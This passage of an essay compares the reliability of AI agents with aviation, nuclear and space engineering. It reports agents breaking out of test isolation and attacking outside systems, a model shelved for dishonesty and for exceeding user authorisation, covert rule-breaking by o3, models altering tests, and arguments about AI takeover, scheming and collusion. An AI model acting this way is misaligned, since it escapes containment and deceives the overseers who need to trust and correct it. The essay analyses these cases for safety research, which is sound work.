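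Predictions for nuclear reactors were more accurate. In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have since run for roughly that many reactor-years, so the estimate implies about one meltdown. Three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have melted five cores.

Whether this refutes the estimate depends on whether one counts damaged cores or accidents. If the five meltdowns were independent, the chance of seeing so many would be 0.4%. But one tsunami caused the three at Fukushima, and counting accidents instead gives a probability of 8%, which casts doubt on the estimate but doesn't refute it. Moreover, the study examined American designs, which differ greatly from Chernobyl's. American reactors have had one such accident in about 5,000 reactor-years, and the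 estimate gives a 22% chance of at least one in that time. The record suggests that the prediction was too optimistic, perhaps by a factor of three to five, but not by a factor of 1,000.

Airliners are the favourable case. JATR gives a recent five-year average of one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. If an average flight lasts two hours, that is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ fatal crashes per flight hour from all causes. If system failures cause 10% of these crashes, as regulators assumed when they set their limits, the rate from system failures is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, a fifth of the 10⁻⁷ allowed for all of an airliner's systems.

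| System | Predicted or allowed | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Space Shuttle, loss per flight | 1 in 100,000 (managers), about 1 in 100 (engineers) | 1 in 68 |
| Reactor core melt, accidents per reactor-year | 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 7,000 |
| Airliner, catastrophic system failures per flight hour | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 50 million, if systems cause 10% of fatal crashes |

The airliner figure is an average across new designs and designs with long records. At about 50 million flight hours a year, a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour would allow five catastrophic system failures a year across the world's fleet. The two crashes caused by MCAS within five months were below that limit, but both involved one new model that made up a small part of the fleet.

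## How reliable present AI systems are by these standards

Airlines count their flights and investigators count the crashes, so engineers can compare predicted failure rates for airliners with observed ones. Developers of AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks, rarely publish either kind of count. Researchers have instead measured how often agents complete ordinary tasks. The best models fail at these far more often than aircraft equipment fails, although few of the failures would hurt anyone.

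### Why trained models do not fit the usual methods

To measure a system's reliability, engineers must know exactly what it is supposed to do. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, point out that an agent's intended function includes planning, adapting, and dealing safely with people and other agents in open-ended surroundings. Nobody can write down the correct action for every such situation, so developers train the model on examples and on scores for its answers. The scores are an imperfect substitute for a specification, because a model can learn to get high scores without doing the job properly.

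Development assurance, the method aviation uses against design errors, traces code back to requirements. A trained model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no programmer chose, so a reviewer can't trace a particular number to a requirement. Coverage tests are also much less informative for a neural network, which performs nearly the same operations on every input. A handful of inputs could run every statement in the program and so meet the coverage rule for software whose failure is "major", but they would show very little about how the model behaves.

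Test results also apply only to inputs like the ones tested, and users keep entering different ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. When some employees tried it, it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

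### Copies that make the same mistakes

Every copy of a model contains the same learned numbers, so all copies share the same flaws. A language model's answers can vary from run to run, so a second attempt is more useful than a second copy of an ordinary program, but only on tasks where the outcome also varies.

Suppose a model always succeeds on 80% of tasks and fails half the time on the other 20%, so it fails on 10% of tasks overall. Two copies would both fail on 20% × 50% × 50% = 5% of tasks, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. If the model instead always failed on the same 10% of tasks, a second copy would not help.

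Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together. They conclude that engineers should not multiply the agents' reliabilities without evidence that the agents fail independently. This matters for developers who have one model check another's work. Models from different companies may make more varied mistakes, but they probably learned from much of the same text, so developers have to measure how much the mistakes differ.

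Adding agents can also create new weaknesses. If all the agents report to one coordinator, the coordinator is a single point of failure. In some experiments that Pan and colleagues cite, agents exceeded their authority more often as a task passed through more levels of delegation, even when they completed more tasks.

### Task lengths at a stated success rate

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. It calls this the model's time horizon and expresses it as the time a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes.

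If a model had a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, its horizon for a success rate s would be

horizon at s = (50% horizon) × ln(1/s) / ln 2

This gives an 80% horizon that is 32% of the 50% horizon, and a 99.9% horizon that is 0.14% of it. For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 99.9% horizon is 83 seconds.

Claude Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon is at most 19% of its 50% horizon, so a constant chance of failure describes the model poorly. METR fits a different curve, in which the odds of failure grow as a power of the task's length. The last column of the table extrapolates from a curve of that type drawn through these two horizons, assuming the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours.

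| Success rate | Constant chance of failure per minute | Curve through the two figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 16 seconds |

The measured horizon is probably shorter because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A model may fail at some short tasks every time, for reasons unrelated to their length.

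The last two rows are extrapolations, not measurements. By the rule of three, showing a 99.9% success rate for tasks of one length would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In March 2026 it corrected its model and cut the values for recent AI models by up to 20%, and in June it said its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

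Most failed tasks end in something like a program that doesn't work, which a person can notice and discard, so a 99.9% time horizon of 83 seconds is not the time until a disaster. Time horizons don't measure how often failures are dangerous or how often nothing stops the dangerous ones. An agent can also do something dangerous while producing a correct result, and a score based only on the result would count that as a success.

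### Whether reliability has risen with capability

A model with an 80% success rate might succeed every time on 80% of tasks and always fail the rest, or it might succeed 80% of the time on each task. In the first case, a user could learn which tasks the model can do and give it only those. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran every task five times to tell these cases apart.

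The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The 165 GAIA tasks require web browsing, file handling and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made tools fail 20% of the time. From the results, they calculated twelve metrics in four groups.

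| Dimension | What the metrics compare | Main results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Outcomes, actions and costs across repeated runs | Outcomes varied a lot in all models |
| Robustness | Success with and without faults, new formats and rewording | Most models coped with faults and formats; many were sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | Stated confidence and actual success | Confidence matched average success better in recent models, but often didn't separate successes from failures |
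| Safety | Frequency and severity of broken rules | Fewer violations in recent models; wrong charges and refunds were the most common |

If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction p of runs, the consistency of the outcome is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds 80% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent with an 80% success rate has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent runs, but only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five. Someone who can pick the best of five attempts will therefore have a much higher opinion of the agent than someone who has to rely on each one.

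Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score. Across models released over 24 months, the score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

The result depends partly on how reliability is defined. A model that goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time drops from 1 to 0 on outcome consistency, though any user would prefer the newer model. In the usual engineering sense, the success rate is a measure of reliability, and it improved. The user's ability to tell whether a particular run will succeed has lagged behind, which still matters a great deal if nobody checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an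 agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable working alone.

They keep safety out of the combined score so that good averages can't hide rare, severe harm. But their safety score separates levels of severity far less than aviation's table does. It weights violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so each step up doubles the weight, whereas each step above "minor" in aviation's table makes the limit 100 times stricter. An agent that caused the worst class of harm on 1% of its tasks would score 0.99.

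The tests are also far too small to reveal rare disasters. Even if all 130 runs (five for each of 26 tasks) were independent and none contained a severe violation, the rule of three would only put the rate below 2.3%. Repeated runs of one task are not independent, so the true limit is higher. Rabanser and colleagues also used a language model to judge violations. They tried only one set of supporting software for each group of tasks, and another set could give different results.

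### What a valid claim has to state

A percentage like 2.3% is useful only if the reader knows what counts as a failure and where the figure applies. Pan and colleagues require a definition of failure that includes unacceptable ways of getting a result, such as unauthorised actions and breaches of privacy. They also require documented evidence and a description of the operating conditions, including the intended users, the expected inputs, the tools, and any deliberate attacks. The evidence holds only while these conditions stay materially the same, so anything affected by a new model, prompt or tool has to be tested again.

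They also count a correct answer as a failure if it follows from invalid reasoning, and they count stopping to ask for help as a success if the agent does so because its reasoning is incomplete. This is sensible when the reasoning authorises an action, since an agent that is right by luck may not be right again. But it makes failures harder to count because, as they acknowledge, the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its answer.

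Pan and colleagues' best example of a usable record comes from self-driving cars. Companies testing in California had to report each disengagement, which is when a car leaves autonomous mode. Four companies reported their mileage and 479 disengagements between December 2017 and November 2019, so Pan and colleagues could calculate rates per mile and see whether the rates were falling.

Waymo's disengagement rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but this trend can't be distinguished from no change once the variation in monthly counts is taken into account. The counts varied about twice as much as they would if disengagements were independent, which raises the standard error from 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points. With the smaller error, the improvement would look fairly convincing. Cruise and Pony AI still showed improvement after the same correction. Even with good records, 479 events supported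 only modest conclusions, and crashes are far rarer than disengagements.

### Tests that reached outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

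OpenAI tightened its isolation of models, network access and permissions, and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). But on 20 September a model in training got past the isolation again and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

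Each of these tests relied on the assumption that the agents could not reach real systems. One breach is enough to refute that assumption for a particular setup. The incidents also cast doubt on treating a model's behaviour and its containment as independent layers of protection, because a model that is better at finding weaknesses in a test target may also be better at finding them in its containment. Hundreds of agents joined the July attack, so they can hardly count as hundreds of independent trials.

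The incidents still don't give a failure rate. Pan and colleagues use such reports only to classify causes, because the reports don't include the total number of tasks or hours the agents ran. Four incidents in 1,000 tests would be a far higher rate than four in a million. It is also unclear whether July's attack should count as one failure or 700. Developers had reduced or disabled ordinary safeguards in some of the tests, so even a known rate would not apply to a public product. The count also includes only breaches somebody noticed, and developers changed their systems afterwards.

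OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that a company should not rely on isolation alone. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access, monitors most of their uses, and has its strongest models try to break out so that engineers can find the gaps. IT之家 reports that a new control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. This helps if a person or monitor notices the problem in time to give the instruction.

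### Safety cases for the most capable models

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases as a way for developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

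Google DeepMind published one of the clearest examples in 2025. It argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two parts:

- To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and an awareness of its own situation.
- The model's performance on test tasks indicates that it lacks at least one of these.

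If both parts are right, the conclusion follows, and nobody has to show that the model has good goals. But the claim is categorical, and DeepMind did not publish an estimate of the remaining risk with it, so a reader can't tell whether the argument is meant to show a risk of one in ten or one in a million. If there were a 10% chance that the first part was wrong, even excellent results on the tests in the second part could not make up for it.

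*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers who spent about four person-months on the case. They praised its openness and clear structure but couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment. The case didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold, such as losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from one incident. It also didn't say whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and safeguards, or who would use the model in "internal deployment", which could mean one research team or a company with about 185,000 employees.

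DeepMind's paper also lacked an assessment of how critical the system was, which engineers use to decide how rigorous the evidence must be. The reviewers had no documents identifying hazards or quantifying risks. They noted that a model is more useful when it is aware of its situation, so a developer has a reason to build an ability that the safety case relies on the model not having. They wanted the case to specify what behaviour would invalidate it.

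The reviewers' most important objection is to DeepMind's claim that a model would need stealth to cause severe harm. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans, so a model would need comparable skill. The reviewers found no worked examples supporting this premise and offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

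Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but CrowdStrike's was clearly above it. Both accidents show that one bad change can pass ordinary checks and do enormous damage without any deception, though they don't show how easily a saboteur would escape notice. An agent that is allowed to make such changes could cause severe harm by mistake, which an argument about scheming doesn't cover.

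### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Safety cases usually concern deployment, but the 2026 incidents happened during testing and training. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its actions. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

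OpenAI's training safety guidelines cover a model's training, containment, and live monitoring, but not its deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the guidelines, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and keep records that nobody can alter. Someone from another team should write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Each senior reviewer should be able to veto the training run, and training should pause automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert in time.

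These measures are sensible, and the dissenting report directly addresses the danger that developers will believe their own arguments. But like aviation's software guidance, the guidelines prescribe activities rather than a failure rate. AI training has no safety record like aviation's to justify that approach, and the incidents that prompted the guidelines are evidence against it.

OpenAI's checks can stop a release. In September the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest than its predecessor about its actions and had gone beyond what users authorised. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought the guidelines would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI fully carried them out, but might not be enough. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, wants AI companies to have the redundancy of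 nuclear plants and busy airports, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, including that models have not tried to subvert OpenAI's safeguards during internal use and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo could use the first claim to set an upper limit on the rate of attempts if it also learned how many tasks the models had performed and how many attempts the monitors would miss.

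The National Research Council judged the Shuttle's reviewers partly by whether they chose what to examine. OpenAI's assessors have their own staff, but they work within a scope agreed with the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi objects that their engagements are short, their access to employees is limited, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

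Companies that build products on these models have even less evidence to rely on. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagine a robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its product code. The robot maker's safety case would need to include a safety case for the agent, just as an aircraft manufacturer needs evidence about an engine. The researchers report that frontier developers do not currently supply safety cases for this purpose.

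OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that companies should also show adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. They would set the levels mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but the values come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

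## Systems that must work the first time

When its models broke out of their test environments in 2026, OpenAI could stop training, look for the gaps and change its safeguards. Engineers who send a probe to another planet can do very little once something breaks, because they get only one real attempt. They have no record of failures from which to estimate a failure rate. They also can't test the finished probe under the exact conditions it will face, because those exist only on the mission.

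### The loss of Mars Observer

NASA launched Mars Observer in September 1992 to study Mars from orbit. On 21 August 1993, three days before the probe was due to arrive, its computer began to pressurize the fuel tanks so that the main engine could fire. The computer first switched off the transmitter to protect its tubes from shock, according to *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified*, a statement by JPL, the laboratory that ran the mission. Controllers never regained contact with the probe.

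NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993) considers about 60 possible failures and identifies a leak as the most probable. The probe's engine burned a hydrazine fuel with nitrogen tetroxide, an oxidizer that ignites the fuel on contact. One-way valves should have kept the oxidizer out of the tubes that pressurized the tanks, but some probably seeped through during the 11-month flight. Pressurizing the tanks would then have pushed it towards the fuel, and the reaction would have burst a tube. According to Malin Space Science Systems' *The Loss of Mars Observer* (1995), leaking gas and fuel would probably have set the probe spinning. Its computer would then have switched to an emergency mode that interrupted the stored commands, leaving the transmitter off.

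The investigators described their explanation as "supported (but not proven)". They couldn't exclude a short circuit, a broken pressure regulator or a part that shot out of an explosive valve, because the probe had sent no data during the critical minutes. An airliner crash, by contrast, usually leaves wreckage and flight recorders to examine. The investigators wanted future spacecraft to keep transmitting during critical events.

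NASA's response to problems on earlier missions probably contributed to the loss of Mars Observer. The original plan was to pressurize the tanks five days after launch. But other spacecraft had run into problems after pressurizing early, as AIP's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* (1994) recounts, so in February 1992 managers decided to wait until the probe approached Mars. The delay avoided those problems but introduced an unknown risk, because valves intended to hold for five days near Earth now had to hold for 11 months in much colder conditions.

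The designers had also tried to save money by reusing parts and procedures from satellites in Earth orbit. Reuse is normally a sound way to avoid new faults, but a part's good record is evidence of reliability only under similar conditions. Drew Ex Machina's *First Pictures Views of Mars from NASA's Mars Observer* (2023) points out that the propulsion system came from an Earth satellite and was not designed for delayed pressurization. The investigators concluded that NASA had relied too much on these existing parts and procedures for a fundamentally different mission.

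NASA was able to try again after losing Mars Observer. *Isolate the Propulsion Pressurization System from the Propellant Tanks* (NASA, 1996) recorded the lesson for later designers, and Mars Global Surveyor, which NASA launched the same year, studied the planet until 2006. Whether a project has only one attempt therefore depends on what has to survive, since the loss of Mars Observer ended that mission but not the exploration of Mars.

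### Preparing for conditions that nobody can reproduce

Engineers who have only one attempt need to understand the system well enough to predict its behavior. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* describes how they do this. Its author is a physicist whose colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles and a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere.

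Engineers first establish exactly what the system must do and which temperatures, vibrations and other stresses it will meet. To see where they need margins or backups, they then build a model that predicts the performance of the whole from the properties of its parts, including what happens when a part fails. Finally, they shake the hardware, spin it in a centrifuge, heat it, cool it and expose it to radiation, though each test covers only some of the mission's conditions.

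The tests check the model as well as the hardware. Suppose the model predicts that a circuit will reach 40°C in a vacuum chamber, but it reaches 55°C. The circuit may still work and pass the test, but the engineers now know that their model leaves something out, and that omission might make the circuit fail closer to the Sun. If hundreds of measurements match the predictions, the engineers have a reason to trust the model in conditions they can't test. The Parker sensor package worked the first time it flew through the Sun's atmosphere.

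Partial tests still leave a gap, which Bayes' theorem can express. Let d be the chance that a design has a fatal flaw, and m the chance that the tests would miss such a flaw. If the design passes, the chance that it has a fatal flaw is

dm / (1 − d + dm)

If a system has a 20% chance of a fatal flaw before testing and the tests miss one such flaw in ten, passing reduces that chance to 2.4%. Suppose that one fatal flaw in 20 appears only after months in space. Even perfect tests on the ground would miss those flaws, so the chance couldn't fall below about 1.2%. To reduce it further, engineers would need a more accurate model or a simpler design with fewer ways to fail. If Mars Observer had had a valve that completely sealed off the oxidizer until arrival, engineers wouldn't have needed to know how fast the one-way valves leaked.

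Engineers can also expose a system to danger in stages, so that early failures do less harm. SpaceX's first full Starship rocket blew up in April 2023 with nobody on board, and the company could build another. But this only helps with dangers that show up in the early stages. A fault in the cabin's air supply, for example, might not matter until there is a crew.

### The case that superintelligence allows only one attempt

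In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that people would not survive a failure of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human. Barrett and colleagues restate the argument as four claims: developers can reach ASI with current techniques, its goals would be incompatible with human survival, it could overpower human oversight, and the first lethal failure would be final. The fourth claim is the main subject of Yudkowsky's essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026).

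One of the essay's three premises is that a failure could be irrecoverable. A superintelligence that turned against people might kill them or permanently take control, and then nobody could switch it off and try again. Yudkowsky doesn't think a plan for correcting mistakes removes this danger, because the means of correction can fail too. For example, NASA built the Viking 1 lander to accept new software by radio after it reached Mars. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could receive no more updates, and NASA never regained contact.

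Another premise is that weaker AI systems differ from the decisive one in ways that matter. Developers can only run experiments that wouldn't kill everyone if they went wrong, so they have to experiment on systems too weak to defeat humanity. A system that reasons well will know it can't win yet. Yudkowsky compares this to testing whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten, which an intelligent thief would repay.

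The last premise is that current understanding is too poor to bridge the gap. NASA lost Mars Observer even though it knew the relevant physics almost perfectly, had flown earlier probes and had spent years preparing. (Yudkowsky says the probe exploded when its engine restarted, whereas the investigators placed the explosion during pressurization, but his argument doesn't depend on the timing.) Researchers understand far less about what happens inside a language model. Yudkowsky thinks the most important skill in fields with little room for error is recognising which projects are too hard. An aerospace engineer would refuse to build a contagious virus that reverses ageing, because no amount of checking can make up for not knowing how such a virus would work.

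Yudkowsky says that space probes built with very serious methods succeed more often than not, but he gives no count. Even an accurate count would be a poor guide to AI, because it would cover only missions that engineers considered feasible, and they might have refused an AI project.

The argument needs all three premises. If people could recover from a failure, they could learn by repairing it, as they did in aviation. If the decisive system behaved like weaker ones, developers could find its flaws by testing the weaker ones. And if researchers understood AI as well as the Parker engineers understood their sensors, they might succeed the first time. Together, the premises show only that success would be difficult. The likelihood of failure depends on how well existing methods work, which the essay mostly leaves to Yudkowsky's earlier writing.

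### Learning from weaker systems

Researchers call an AI aligned if it reliably acts as its developers intend. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had earlier accused Yudkowsky of switching between two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical attempt, and that they can't learn anything about it beforehand. In the essay, Yudkowsky rejects the second claim. He thinks people can learn something from experiments with weaker systems, but not enough. Several commenters replied that the dispute is then about how much people can learn beforehand, and that Yudkowsky doesn't try to estimate how far short this would fall.

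Sam Marks thinks that each new level of AI capability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with less capable systems can substantially reduce it. The total risk depends on how that chance changes from level to level. Suppose it is 10% at the first level. If it stayed at 10%, the chance of a catastrophe over ten levels would be 65%. If preparation halved it at each new level, the total would never exceed 19%, however many levels there were. But if capability grew faster than understanding, the chance could rise with each level. If it started at 1% and doubled each time, the total would reach 51% over six levels.

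*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes having AI systems do most of the work needed for understanding to keep pace with capability. Developers would first train agents on research tasks that take a human expert 12 months and can still be checked. They would then ask these agents to build a system that follows instructions on 24-month tasks, and repeat the process in steps small enough that no system has to oversee one much smarter than itself. Several 12-month agents could jointly grade one 24-month agent and test it on problems whose answers they already have, such as forecasting past events.

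As evidence that good behaviour can carry over, the essay cites experiments in which models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also followed them in programming and in other languages. It doesn't claim that this makes superintelligence safe. It concludes that the arguments are compatible with a probability of AI takeover anywhere from 10% to 90%, and that Yudkowsky's figure of more than 98% is overconfident.

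Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated this proposal in their book. They argue that an AI able to solve alignment would have to be smarter than human geniuses, and that nobody could trust such an AI before solving alignment. The essay replies that thousands of agents, each capable of a year's research, might together be enough, even if none was a genius.

A commenter raised the more practical difficulty that current models still cheat on hour-long programming tasks. Developers can catch some of this automatically, for example by checking whether a model has altered the tests it was supposed to pass. It is much harder to judge whether a proposed change to an AI makes it more obedient or only better at evading oversight. The proposal therefore works best for research whose results people can check, and much alignment research doesn't produce such results.

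Both sides can cite experiments on deception. In tests published in 2025, OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini sometimes took covert actions that violated their instructions, and training made this rarer but didn't eliminate it. The essay's author answered that the behaviour was rare in most of the tests and that models which rarely scheme tend to report one another. One of the researchers behind the tests replied that even a measured rate of zero wouldn't show that the problem was solved, because a model that had learned to recognise tests would also score zero.

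### The cost of getting it right the first time

After the Starship explosion, Yudkowsky compared aligning superintelligence to landing such a rocket safely on its first flight. Critics objected that SpaceX hadn't been trying to do that. The company could afford to lose an uncrewed rocket, so it flew early and expected to learn from failures. The explosion is weak evidence of how much a first-time success would have cost.

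One critic suggested judging the difficulty of getting AI right the first time by how much it would add to the cost. An extra 10% would be manageable, doubling the cost would be a problem, and multiplying it by ten would mean solving a hard political problem, presumably because competitors would be tempted not to pay. The critic also stressed that having no second chance after a failure is different from having no chance to experiment beforehand.

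Another participant guessed that the odds of failure fall only logarithmically as budget and time grow, which would make a first-time success extremely expensive. Even on a more generous assumption, they added, reducing the chance of failure from 10% to 1% would take ten times the budget and time. The critic thought the generous assumption was more reasonable. Nobody in the discussion had data on how much money and time a similar reduction would take for AI. If companies are racing, even 10% more money and time might be more than some of them would accept voluntarily.

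### Noticing a failure in time

A disaster that unfolds slowly can leave people time to stop it. For example, developers might catch an AI trying to seize power and learn from the attempt.

Yudkowsky answers with the Maginot Line, the fortifications France began building in 1929. French commanders defended the Ardennes forest more lightly because they expected an invading army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through it, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the German army came through quickly, and France fell. The invasion was gradual and France could survive losing any one skirmish, but it had no time to rebuild its defences before it lost the war.

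The example shows that gradual change doesn't guarantee enough time, but not that people will usually be too slow. Germany also had only one attempt at that invasion, and it succeeded. The outcome depends on whether people can notice and correct a failure faster than the damage grows, and that has to be estimated separately for AI.

The best reason to doubt the comparison between AI and space probes is probably that AI can help people find its faults. Mars Observer's investigators had no data from the crucial minutes, whereas developers can record what a model writes, run it again and examine its internal computations. They can also have thousands of copies of the model look for flaws. If these methods expose a dangerous goal before the system can act on it, a failure that would have been irrecoverable becomes one that developers can fix.

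But unlike a leaking probe, a model with the wrong goals might have a reason to hide the problem, so its help is least reliable when people need it most. Measurements of a model's internal workings would be more valuable because they don't depend on its honesty, provided that researchers learn to interpret them correctly.

Some people hope that several superintelligences would keep one another in check. Like other forms of redundancy, this is vulnerable to common-cause failures, especially if the systems are copies of one model. Yudkowsky expects the systems to negotiate a deal that benefits them all and leaves humans out.

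### What AI developers could borrow from engineering

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote in 2021 that people worried about extinction from AI were making a very dumb mistake by rejecting the safety practices of other fields. He later called for hundreds of pages of documentation setting out specific behaviours and acceptable error rates for different uses of AI. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is partly a reply to him.

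The essay argues that this kind of specification won't work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI that could found and run an innovative company by itself. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written him a specification for a modern cloud computing business, because the idea didn't exist yet. Much of an AGI's value would come from doing things nobody had thought to specify. An AGI given a list of prohibitions would find loopholes if it obeyed only the letter of the list. If it obeyed the spirit, a one-item list saying "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages.

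According to the essay, the need for deep understanding does transfer, as does the need for safe tests whose measurements can expose gaps in it. The essay describes such understanding and testing as the bare minimum for making something work the first time in a very new situation. An AGI's specification would presumably have to cover motives instead of actions, and the author admits not knowing how to write or test such a specification.

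The author doesn't think that making AI more powerful in small steps can replace this understanding. The essay gives the example of people who worry that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and who test a bomb with a tenth of the yield, then two tenths, and so on. If some yield would ignite the atmosphere, they will discover it only when that happens.

One commenter broadly agreed with the essay but said its argument might seem counterintuitive because AI companies already write long specifications of how their chatbots should behave, and this is a large part of current safety work. Others thought more engineering practice could transfer. One suggested Leveson's methods, which start from the losses to avoid. Her methods address part of the objection, because people can forbid a loss without knowing every correct action. But analysts still have to identify the dangerous states, and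 the controls have to hold against a system that may be better than the analysts at finding ways around them.

Another commenter proposed aiming for very high reliability, such as 99.99%, on narrow tasks. The author replied that reliability in a familiar situation is different from robustness, which means continuing to work when conditions change. A car could be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and useless at high speed in cold rain. Language models can be very reliable at a specific task, but nobody has yet made one that users can't trick into breaking its rules.

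### How much evidence extreme stakes demand

Barrett and colleagues examine how the evidence for a decision should change with the stakes. They compare the choice facing their imaginary robot maker with the one facing governments over Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed treaty to ban the development of superintelligence. Moving from everyday reliability to the level achieved in aviation already takes a "massive increase in rigour and evidence", they write, though they don't put a number on it. They say preventing extinction would require extreme confidence, and they call for well-tested theories, several strong and independent layers of defence, suitable organisations and careful study of any failures.

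They also distinguish four situations by the evidence available to the people deciding.

| System | Available evidence | How far anyone can check the conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exists and is fully testable | Direct tests and operating experience | Directly, within a known tolerance |
| Exists, but is too varied to test fully | Tests of some conditions, experience with similar systems | Partly |
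| Not yet built, but of a known kind | Predecessors, tests of components, mature theory | Only by comparing the argument with precedent and theory |
| Unprecedented | Analogies and disputed theories | Only by judging the quality of the reasoning |

Barrett and colleagues place most new safety-critical designs in the third row, where regulators routinely make decisions, and superintelligence in the fourth. Decisions about superintelligence therefore need the strongest evidence but have the weakest. Barrett and colleagues recommend gradual development and deployment to gain understanding, and the optimists recommend much the same. Both recommendations depend on each step revealing dangers before they become fatal.

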